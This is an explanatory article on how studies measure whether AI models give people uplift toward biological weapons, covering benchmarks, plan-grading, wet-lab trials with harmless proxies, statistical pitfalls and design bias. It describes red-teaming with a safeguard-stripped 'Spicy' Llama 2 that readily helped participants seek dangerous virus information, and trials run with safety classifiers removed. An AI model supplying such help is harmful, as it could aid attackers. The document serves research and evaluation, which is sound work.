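# Pre-registration, blinding and adversarial collaboration in studies of AI and biological risk

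## Uplift studies and what they are used for

Pre-registration, blinding and adversarial collaboration are ways to make a study's result depend as little as possible on what its designers hoped or feared. Researchers who pre-register record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they know the results. Blinding keeps participants or graders from knowing who received what. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree about the answer design the test together. All three methods came from medicine and psychology, and they now matter in the small, young field of research on whether AI systems make it easier for people to build biological weapons.

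Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain laboratory methods and help plan experiments. The worry is that they could assist in biological attacks, because much of the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher could also help an attacker. When Walsh (2024) reviewed the first experiments for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, nobody had reported a case of biological misuse involving AI, so researchers could not observe the threat itself and had to test parts of it.

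Their main tool is the uplift study, in which two groups of similar people attempt the same task. One group, or arm, may use only the internet, while the other may also use an AI system. The difference between their results is an estimate of uplift, which is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. The study includes an internet-only arm because much of the information a chatbot provides is already online. If 30 people in 100 complete a task with AI and 20 in 100 complete it without, the AI system accounts for ten of the 30 successes.

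Definitions of uplift vary. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, defines uplift comparatively, as above, with public tools as the baseline. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines "capability uplift" as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise. The first definition requires a comparison between people, while an AI system working alone could meet the second.

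### Four kinds of evidence

The cheapest evidence comes from question benchmarks, in which researchers give the AI system a fixed set of exam questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes several for Beam, a model that anyone can download. One of them, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, has 200 questions with four to ten statements each, and the model must select all the correct statements and no others. A model that selects only three of four correct statements scores zero on that question, as does a model that refuses to answer. Beam scored 48.5 percent. According to the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, 33 percent is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields. On the text-only part of a virology test, Beam scored 52 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for experts.

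Benchmark scores do not measure danger, because benchmarks do not test what a person can do with a model's help. Reflection AI itself cautions that the molecular biology scores do not establish whether a model can complete a laboratory workflow or improve a user's experimental performance. A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. It was still unclear, the researcher wrote, whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not do without it.

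In studies that use graded written plans, human participants write a plan for a fictional attack, with or without AI, and experts score it. In the Amazon study, experts rated accuracy and completeness on 11-point scales and estimated each plan's chance of success. Gupta and colleagues also distinguished generative uplift, where the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps improve an existing plan. Earlier studies had mostly not separated them. In at least one of the four weapon domains, the two kinds of uplift moved in opposite directions.

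Nobody carries out the plans, so the experts' probabilities are projections, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Walsh thought that the research institute RAND and OpenAI, which ran the first two studies of this kind, worded their conclusions too broadly, because RAND had tested how well participants wrote plans and OpenAI how well they found information, yet both drew conclusions about biological threats in general. Scoring rules can also lose information. According to Walsh, a participant in the OpenAI study who missed an early step got no credit for correct later steps and could score the same as someone who had found nothing.

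Computer-based biology tasks come closer to real work. They involve analysis or design that scientists do on a screen, and researchers can give them to people or to an AI system alone. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, uses 100 tasks in which AI agents working alone interpret raw data from routine experiments. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle biological samples. The tasks don't test that handling, because interpreting an image of a failed experiment doesn't require running the experiment.

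Only hands-on laboratory trials test tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. In the largest such trial, the research group Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on harmless tasks that resemble steps in virology. These trials use no dangerous material and don't cover anything an attacker would have to do outside the laboratory. They are also expensive and slow. Active Site's participants worked in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after newer models had come out.

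Active Site's laboratory trial found no significant difference in overall success, and some readers took this as proof that tacit knowledge is the real barrier. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had often given incorrect advice, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. This suggests that the trial's result reflected the limits of the models at the time at least as much as a lasting limit on what novices can do.

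The four kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions. In a computer-based study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, but the Active Site laboratory study found no significant gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but accuracy on a set of problems and completion of a bench procedure are different measures, so the gap between the two results does not show how much less AI helps with laboratory work.

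The results of a trial also depend on who takes part. The same review predicts that people with basic university training will gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers, while specialists would mostly gain speed and breadth. Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had taken at least one college course in a relevant life science but had not finished a degree. They reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's guidance and that experts did not need it. If the review is right, a trial of complete novices is weak evidence about the people an AI system would help most.

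### The statistics of a trial

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose 200 volunteers each try to grow a harmless yeast culture within a week, 100 using only the internet and 100 using the internet and AI.

*Random assignment* means that a lottery decides which arm each volunteer joins. Say 40 of the 200 volunteers once studied biology. If volunteers chose for themselves, 30 of those 40 might choose the AI arm, which would then do better even if the AI system were useless. A lottery puts about 20 in each arm. It also tends to balance traits that nobody recorded, such as patience.

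The *primary outcome* is the one measure, named in advance, on which the main conclusion rests. Staff in the yeast trial might also record hours worked, quiz marks and spoiled samples, but the main conclusion depends on the outcome the designers named, "a living culture by noon on Friday".

On Friday, 30 of the 100 people in the AI arm have a living culture, and 20 of the 100 in the other arm do. The *risk ratio* is the first success rate divided by the second, which here is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5. The name comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness, but here the "risk" is the probability of succeeding. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common success was, since 3 people in 100 against 2 in 100 also gives 1.5.

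The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI system made no difference. For 30 against 20 it is about 0.10. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so they would report no significant uplift in this trial. The p-value is not the probability that the AI system is useless. It depends on both the size of the effect and the number of participants, and with 1,000 people in each arm and the same success rates, it would fall below 0.001. A significant difference can also be too small to matter, so Gupta and colleagues required both statistical significance and a difference of at least a tenth of the scale's range.

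A 95 percent *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible values. Researchers calculate it by a method that, over many repetitions of the trial, would capture the true value 95 times in 100. For the yeast trial, the interval around the risk ratio runs from about 0.92 to 2.46. This range includes both 1, which means no effect, and 2, which means a doubling of the success rate, so a finding of "no significant uplift" does not show that there was no uplift.

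A 95 percent *credible interval* is the range that contains the true value with 95 percent probability, given the data and a starting assumption, or prior. This is what most readers want to know, but analysts have to choose the prior. If they treat every success rate in each arm as equally likely beforehand, the yeast data give an interval of roughly 0.9 to 2.4, almost the same as before, and a probability of about 95 percent that AI helps at all. A skeptic whose prior was concentrated near "no effect" would get a lower probability from the same 200 people. One analyst can therefore report that the trial found no significant effect and another that AI very probably helps, and both can have calculated correctly.

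### The main human studies, 2023 to 2026

Gupta and colleagues tabulated most of the studies in this list, and the findings up to July 2026 largely follow their summary.

- **2023, Soice and colleagues.** About three groups of non-scientists in a classroom exercise. Chatbots supplied relevant information with both peaceful and harmful uses; with no comparison arm, there was no estimate of uplift.
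- **2024, RAND.** 15 small teams. No significant difference in the viability of plans (p = 0.64).
- **2024, OpenAI.** 50 experts and 50 students. At most mild uplift, not significant after a statistical correction.
- **2024, Anthropic.** 30 experts in three arms, on a mix of weapon types. No significant uplift.
- **2025, Anthropic.** 8 people in a laboratory. No evidence of uplift.
- **2025, Anthropic.** 8 to 10 people per arm, writing plans. An uplift ratio of 2.53 with the Claude Opus 4 model and 1.70 with Claude Sonnet 4.
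- **2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory.** 10 people in a laboratory pilot. A trend in favour of AI, with too few people to confirm it.
- **February 2026, Zhang, Knight and colleagues.** 57 novices on computer-based tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate.
- **February 2026, Active Site.** 153 novices in a laboratory. No significant difference in the primary outcome, modest gains at intermediate steps.
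- **July 2026, Amazon.** 527 participants writing plans, 139 of them in biology. Material uplift in the radiological domain only.
- **November 2026, Reflection AI.** 20 people planning with either Beam or Kimi K3, a rival model. No significant difference, and a median score of zero in both groups.

Three of these eleven studies had 100 participants or more. Unlike the others, the last one had no internet-only arm, so it compares one AI system with another and cannot show uplift in the usual sense. That design fits Reflection AI's question, which was whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from models already in circulation, but the result is not evidence that Beam gives no help.

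### Who relies on the results

AI companies are the most direct users, because they have to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of this kind. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It kept its existing biological safeguards on the public version and reserved the more permissive version for vetted users. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, partly because that model had not improved on several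 of its predecessor's weaknesses.

Human trials are one source of evidence for such judgments. In April 2026, Anthropic listed two for Claude Mythos Preview, alongside automated tests and red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

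Amazon changed its product in response to the radiological finding in its study. The company added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filter, then tested again and found that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Government bodies use the results and also shape the methods. Walsh reported in 2024 that working groups convened by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) were developing standards for this research. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, lists NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among the many organisations that do or fund this work. Lawmakers are less directly involved, but Walsh described them as increasingly concerned. Walsh considered the early studies too limited to settle anything and wanted them to guide better research that policymakers could apply.

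Walsh also saw a problem in deciding who should pay for uplift studies. A company that funds a study of its own model has an apparent conflict of interest when the result is meant to inform regulation or public opinion. A university or nonprofit avoids that conflict, but funding a study does not by itself give it access to unreleased models or versions with the safeguards removed, which may be the ones most worth testing.

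## How a study can confirm what its designers expected

Even researchers with no financial stake in the answer can design a study that will probably produce the finding they expect. Suppose a team asks students to question a chatbot about virology for an hour, and plans to report a danger if the students learn anything useful. Any capable chatbot will teach them something useful, so the team will report a danger whether or not the chatbot makes an attack more likely. The study has *built-in confirmation*, meaning that a feature of its design, scoring or interpretation makes the expected finding likely whether or not it is true.

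### The likelihood ratio

How strongly a result supports a claim depends on how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio. For the claim that an AI system poses a high biological risk, the formula is:

*likelihood ratio = probability of the result if the risk is high ÷ probability of the result if the risk is low*

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the result is equally probable whether or not the hypothesis is true, so it should not change anyone's mind. When a study's design favors the result its designers expect, that result is probable in both cases, which keeps the ratio close to 1.

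Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. A weak test comes out "concerning" 90 percent of the time when the risk is high and 80 percent of the time when it is low. In 100 such cases, the risk would be high in 20 and low in 80, so the test would come out "concerning" in 18 high-risk cases and 64 low-risk ones. A "concerning" result therefore raises the reader's estimate only slightly, from 20 percent to about 22 percent (18 in 82).

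A sharp test also gives a "concerning" result in 90 percent of high-risk worlds, but in only 20 percent of low-risk ones. "Concerning" results therefore come from 18 high-risk worlds and 16 low-risk ones, and the reader's belief that the risk is high rises to 18 in 34, or about 53 percent. The table also includes a third test, which is as biased towards reassurance as the weak test is towards alarm.

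| Test | "Concerning" if risk is high | "Concerning" if risk is low | Likelihood ratio of "concerning" | Belief after "concerning" | Belief after "not concerning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, leans towards alarm | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% | 11% |
| Sharp | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 53% | 3% |
| Weak, leans towards reassurance | 20% | 10% | 2 | 33% | 18% |

In both weak tests, the unexpected result is more informative. If the alarm-prone test comes out "not concerning", the reader's belief falls from 20 percent to 11 percent. A reader who knows which result a study is biased toward should therefore give more weight to the opposite result.

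Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real study, because nobody knows whether its conclusion is true. The ratio is still useful as a reminder to ask how probable the result would have been if the conclusion were false. The pseudonymous critic 1a3orn (2023) likewise argued in *Propaganda or Science* that researchers cannot find evidence for a conclusion unless they also risk finding evidence against it.

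Built-in confirmation can occur even when every recorded number is true, whereas fraud involves inventing or altering data. It also differs from honest error, which can push a result in either direction and which rechecking can expose. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) disclosed an honest error in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They had accidentally left out a required part of the instructions that human participants received for one task.

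If a study's only flaw is its small size, recruiting more people makes its answer more precise. That does not fix a design that builds in the expected result. A study in which students question a chatbot for an hour would still produce a report of danger with 10,000 students. A small study can also have this flaw if researchers treat "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. Suppose a trial has a 20 percent chance of detecting uplift that exists and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. It will find "no significant difference" 80 percent of the time if uplift exists and 95 percent of the time if it doesn't. After that result, someone who had thought uplift was 20 percent likely would lower that estimate only to about 17 percent.

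### The exercises of 2023

The first published exercise with chatbots resembled the example of the students. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). People without scientific training formed three groups of three or four, and each group had one hour and one shared computer to find out from chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The data were the groups' descriptions of what they had found. The researchers concluded that language models will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identify them, "even to people with little or no laboratory training".

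Nobody did laboratory work during that hour, and no group tried the assignment with a search engine alone. Participants could also search the web on their own devices, so it is impossible to tell how much the chatbots contributed. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risk and knew what a deliberate pandemic was. Soice and colleagues called the study a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous pre-registered experiment, and said they found the results concerning enough to publish.

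A few months later, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can modify it. The researchers held a hackathon for 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. Participants used two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the ordinary one and a "Spicy" one without safeguards. They played attackers who stated their purpose openly, and spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a dangerous virus. The researchers then checked the chat logs against a private list of key information.

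The ordinary version almost always refused, and the Spicy version almost always tried to help. This difference is good evidence that removing safeguards changes what a model will do, because the two versions would have behaved alike if safeguards made no difference. No participant obtained everything they would have needed, though one came very close. The hackathon could not show whether the Spicy version was more useful than a search engine, because no group had only a search engine. The researchers had drawn up their list from online resources and scientific publications, so the information was available elsewhere to someone who knew where to look.

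1a3orn criticised both exercises after following the biological citations in a policy paper on open-source AI from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The experimental support in those citations rested on the MIT classroom exercise. In 1a3orn's view, a case for restricting open models needs evidence that a model supplies information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that missing information is what stops attackers. Neither exercise tested these points. Apart from unpublished data held by Anthropic, 1a3orn found nothing in the chain of research that could have led to the conclusion that open models are safe.

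1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy had funded many of the groups involved, and suspected that the foundation had got the science it wanted. A commenter, Smith, replied that the foundation had also funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological risk. That weakens the charge of funder bias but doesn't address the missing control group.

In the discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, one of the hackathon's researchers agreed that a search-engine control would have made the study more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. But the researcher maintained that the main claim was about future models, which will be more capable and make fewer mistakes. Gopal and colleagues had argued in the paper that models matter even when the information is public, because they explain it to non-experts in one place and help people judge quickly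 whether a plan is feasible.

Both arguments are reasonable, but the hackathon did little to support them. If the Spicy version had failed completely, the researchers could still have said that later models would succeed. Their conclusion depends on a forecast about AI progress that they could have made without the 17 participants. Models have improved a great deal since Llama 2, so the forecast has held up fairly well, but the hackathon did not test it.

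An employee of SecureBio, the organisation behind both exercises, offered a different defence in the same discussion. The employee said that people who work on biological risk often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish, so the public evidence understates the case. The employee admitted that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong, and that secrecy makes the mistake harder to correct. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants laws passed on the basis of secret information should state beforehand what would count as evidence against the risk, and should pay trusted critics to take part in the research.

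### Seven places where a study can lean

A missing control group is the easiest of these flaws to see. Several other design choices can bias a study, each towards either alarm or reassurance.

The *scenario* specifies who the imagined attacker is and what they lack. The hackathon's participants had to find information, so its scenario assumed that information is the obstacle, which favours an alarming result. A scenario favours a reassuring result if it leaves out the people AI would help most, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the real risk depends on who those people are. A university commentary, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), describes an untested case in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and leaves the bench work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. A trial in which novices do everything by hand could find no uplift even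 if AI would help a novice who delegated the bench work.

Even a study with a control group may mismeasure uplift. Participants who know they are in the group without AI may give up early, which exaggerates uplift. If they use AI anyway, secretly or by accident, the measured uplift shrinks. Accidental use can happen because ordinary search engines now show AI-written summaries. Zhang and colleagues told their control group to use a search setting without these summaries and logged all use of models on the study's platform, but they could not rule out use elsewhere. Reflection AI's comparison of two AI systems can also make the risk look smaller than it is if readers take it as a measure of total uplift.

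Tasks tend to overstate risk when they reward what models already do well. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, describe a benchmark whose makers inserted errors into public laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. A high score may exaggerate the risk, because a real attacker could use the correct public version. Active Site's researchers, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), likewise thought that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help in a physical laboratory. A virology exercise by Zhang and colleagues had the opposite bias. They gave every participant the scientific paper that the exercise was based on, so nobody had to search for sources, a step where AI might have helped.

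The *outcome measure* can favour alarm if, like the hackathon's list of key information, it records what the model supplied rather than what the person could then do. It can favour reassurance if the task is so hard that hardly anyone completes it. In Active Site's trial, only about 5 percent of either group completed the whole workflow, so a difference between the groups would have been hard to detect on that measure.

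The hackathon's scoring also favoured an alarming result. Whenever participants failed to obtain a piece of information, the researchers questioned the Spicy version themselves, and each time they found that it could supply the answer. These extra tests could only strengthen the case against the model, and the people running them were experts who already knew the answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested models without human users on the virology exercise, their scoring favoured a reassuring result. They counted every refusal as a zero, although a persistent user might have got an answer on another attempt.

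Researchers can also bias the interpretation of a result. A conclusion about future models leans towards alarm when no result from a present model could contradict it. A table in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) leans towards reassurance. Its caption states that, of the four early studies listed, all those with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk, but the entry for Anthropic's 2024 study gives the finding as "minor uplift" and its statistical significance as unclear. Treating an unreported significance test as a non-significant result makes the evidence look more reassuring than it was.

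The last choice is *what to publish*. Soice and colleagues published because their results were concerning, and they probably would not have written a paper if the chatbots had been unhelpful. Ho and Berg point out that AI companies may instead gain from testing or reporting too little, because finding a danger brings extra safety work and delay.

Selective publication can make good studies less informative. Suppose ten teams independently run the sharp test from the table, and journals print only "concerning" results. If the risk is high, at least one such paper will almost certainly appear. If the risk is low, the chance of at least one is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. For a reader who knows only that a "concerning" paper exists, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.12, which raises a 20 percent belief that the risk is high to 22 percent, no more than a single weak test would.

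### Four times as accurate

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from SecureBio and the company Scale AI, is much stronger than the exercises of 2023. It had an internet-only condition, 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems, and participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest set. It also shows how much the choice of outcome can affect readers' impression of a study.

The researchers recruited ten people from fields such as English, film and psychology to answer the written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Each alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so differences in ability mattered less, but six of the eight problem sets depended on these ten people. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on the long coding problems, each either with AI or without it. Those with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025 and compare their answers.

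In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. In the results section they label that interval an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the percentages. Accuracy was about 5 percent without AI and just over 17 percent with it, a ratio of roughly 3.4 and a gain of about 12 percentage points. Novices with AI still got 83 percent of questions wrong, or about five in six, compared with 95 percent for those without. The same data could support an alarming headline, "four times as accurate", or a reassuring one, "still wrong five times in six".

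The scoring rule affects the ratio too. Three of the eight problem sets, including the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, gave no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose that each question has five statements, and that a novice judges each one correctly 55 percent of the time alone and 70 percent of the time with AI. The chance of getting all five right is 0.55⁵, or 5 percent, without AI and 0.70⁵, or 17 percent, with it. Scoring each statement separately would show that AI made novices about 1.3 times as accurate, while scoring whole questions would give a ratio of 3.3. The AI group also did better when Zhang and colleagues counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, so the direction of the effect does not depend on the scoring rule.

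Results also varied by task. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without. On the long virology exercise, where everyone received the key paper, scores were 53 percent with AI and 58 percent without, which was not a significant difference. A designer who had chosen only this exercise would have reported no uplift.

Zhang and colleagues also found that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets where they had expert scores. On the virology questions, the experts scored 22 percent and the novices with AI scored 28 percent. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices could take up to an hour and a half on those sets. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from the extra time. Scale AI suggests on its page about the study that AI can sometimes approximate years of study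 in hours, but outscoring experts who had less time is much weaker evidence than that phrase implies.

The claim about safeguards is weaker still. In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues write that 89.6 percent of participants "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information, but in the results they describe the same figure as the share who gave no indication of difficulty. That share would include participants who never met a refusal and those who met one but did not mention it. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, objects that most of the questions were too harmless to trigger safeguards, so a lack of friction was to be expected. The post goes too far in treating the long virology exercise as the only sensitive task, since two other sets dealt with practical virology and human pathogens. But a model's answer to a question it has no reason to refuse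 is not evidence of whether its safeguards work.

Before the study began, AI was already very likely to raise novices' scores. On the questions about human pathogens, models working alone averaged 41 percent, while novices with only the internet scored 10 percent. A participant who copied a model's answers would have done far better than the control group. The result is strong evidence that AI can help novices give better answers to hard biology questions, but much weaker evidence that it makes attacks more likely, because novices would show the same gain even if a lack of laboratory skill or materials stopped almost every attacker. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, though they leave open how their findings apply to laboratory work.

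### What reviewers made of the evidence

Peppin and colleagues asked whether the research up to 2024 supported the attention that governments and companies were giving to AI and biological risk. They argued that researchers need a sound account of how AI could increase the risk and a robust way to test it, and that the field had neither. They criticised Soice and colleagues for omitting an internet baseline and Anthropic for omitting methodological details. They noted that one contractor, Gryphon Scientific, had been involved in three of the four studies they tabulated. They concluded that the language models of the time posed no immediate risk, but did not dismiss the risk from future models.

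They mainly recommended studying the whole chain from an intention to an attack, including materials, equipment and practical skill, because better information may change little if other steps remain difficult. How much it changes depends on how the steps combine. If difficulty adds up like hours of work, and information accounts for one hour in a thousand, removing that hour hardly matters. If an attacker must succeed at each step in turn, and the steps are independent, the probabilities multiply. Doubling the chance of success at one step doubles the overall chance, however hard the other steps are. The overall chance may still be tiny, so whole-chain research is needed to find out how large the risk is, but a difficult laboratory step does not by itself cancel uplift at an earlier one.

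Peppin and colleagues may themselves lean toward finding low risk. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, companies that develop language models, and they open their conclusion with the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Applying the maxim here makes low risk the default and puts the burden of proof on those who argue that the risk is high. A reader who thinks it extraordinary that an expert-level tutor would make no difference could use the same maxim to demand extraordinary evidence for that claim.

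Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, examined how eight AI companies tested for biological risk in mid-2025. They found that benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. They argued that a low benchmark score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous. This follows from the likelihood ratio. A model that can help an attacker will almost certainly do well on biology questions, so a low score is very improbable if the risk is high. Many models that add little danger will also do well, so a high score is probable whether the risk is high or low. By 2025 models were scoring high on most public benchmarks, and the tests had lost most of their ability to distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

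Many other tests were published with too little detail for outsiders to judge them. In Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, the internet-only group scored 25 percent, and the threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, which Ho and Berg pointed out would be 125 percent. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether a participant could score that high. If the maximum was 100 percent, no model could have crossed the threshold, and staying below it would have shown nothing about a model's risk. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy protects the public, but a scoring range would not help an attacker.

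Even so, they largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out that the model would help amateurs. That policy is defensible when a mistake could kill many people. But it does not show that the risk is high, because a company using tests this imprecise could not rule out danger even if the model were safe.

### Whether scenarios help create the threat

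Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how social conditions shape scientific knowledge, question the starting point of this research. Kathleen Vogel argued in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American assessments of biological weapons concentrated on technology and paid too little attention to the people and workplaces that make it function. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that expertise in past weapons programmes was hard to transfer and depended heavily on how the programmes were organised and managed. If they are right, a scenario about one person with a chatbot leaves out much of what made real programmes fail.

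Scenarios may also help produce the threat they describe. A team imagines an attack that depends on information and builds an exercise around it. Policy papers then cite the exercise as evidence, and funders pay for more research on the same scenario. 1a3orn traced part of such a loop in the citations of 2023. The press can spread the idea further. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) opened an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with headlines that gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them. Gopal and colleagues themselves wrote that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". If so, publicity claiming that an attack has become easy could encourage someone to attempt one, even if the claim is false.

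There is little direct evidence for that last step, and the historical argument does not settle the question. Peppin and colleagues cite Ouagrham-Gormley's book to support the view that the need for skill and organisation limits who could misuse AI tools. Zhang and colleagues cite the same book for the importance of expertise, but argue that AI may be supplying it. Past programmes show that expertise was a barrier, but they cannot show whether it will remain one for novices with an AI tutor.

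The best reply to critics of scenarios is that research on a rare catastrophe has to begin with a scenario. Waiting until there were enough real attacks to study would defeat the purpose of the research. Without some account of who the attacker is and what they need, a designer cannot choose participants, a task or a measure of success. Peppin and colleagues, despite their doubts, also want a detailed threat model before any testing.

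A study can assume a scenario and still leave its result open. Engineers assume a crash in every crash test, and they still learn which cars protect the driver. Similarly, an uplift study can assume a determined attacker, as long as its participants have a real chance of failing with AI and of succeeding without it.

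## Randomized laboratory trials with harmless stand-ins

A beginner may be unable to carry out correct advice from an AI system, or may overcome patchy advice by trying again. A hands-on trial can reveal either outcome because participants have to act on what they read. To keep such a trial safe, researchers use a benign proxy, which is a harmless organism or task that requires skills similar to those needed for a dangerous one.

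The results of such a trial can contradict either side's predictions. People who expect AI to help attackers predict that participants with AI will finish more often than those without it. People who see tacit knowledge as the main barrier predict that beginners will mostly fail, whatever they read.

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argued for hands-on tests after running a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They use "real uplift" to mean that an AI system improves an untrained person's practical skills enough for that person to perform a complex technical task competently. They see a large gap between describing a dangerous project and executing it, especially for people without expertise.

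Hands-on trials mainly correct a bias in the outcome measure. The researchers in the 2023 hackathon could count a model's answer as progress towards an attack, but hands-on trials measure a physical result, such as a machine's count of living cells. The choice of scenario, participants and task can still favour one result.

### How Active Site ran its trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports Active Site's trial of 153 novices from the Boston area, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so some were new to laboratory work but not to biology. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end of the study, against a norm of 100.

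All participants took safety training and a four-hour course on using language models. They were then randomly assigned, 77 to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025 they had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

The internet arm could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and scientific papers, and could read discussion forums but not post in them. Filters blocked chatbots, the AI summaries in search results, email and messaging. The AI arm had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which normally screen out dangerous requests, so safeguards were less likely to hide what the models could contribute. The trial cannot show which model helped most because participants could switch between them.

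There were five tasks:

- **Micropipetting:** measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
- **Cell culture:** keeping human cells alive over several generations.
- **Molecular cloning:** assembling pieces of DNA.
- **Virus production:** making a harmless virus.
- **RNA quantification:** measuring how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains.

Together the tasks model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they wanted. The pre-registered primary outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each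 sample came from.

### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6 percent). The p-value was 0.759, which is this high because the researchers used a one-sided test for whether the AI arm did better, and it did slightly worse.

| Outcome | AI arm | Internet arm | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
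|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every interval in the table includes 1. The interval for the primary outcome is very wide, from a reduction of three quarters to more than a doubling. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8 percent and AI would have appeared to help. The researchers say in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary of the trial, that one or two lucky participants could change this result.

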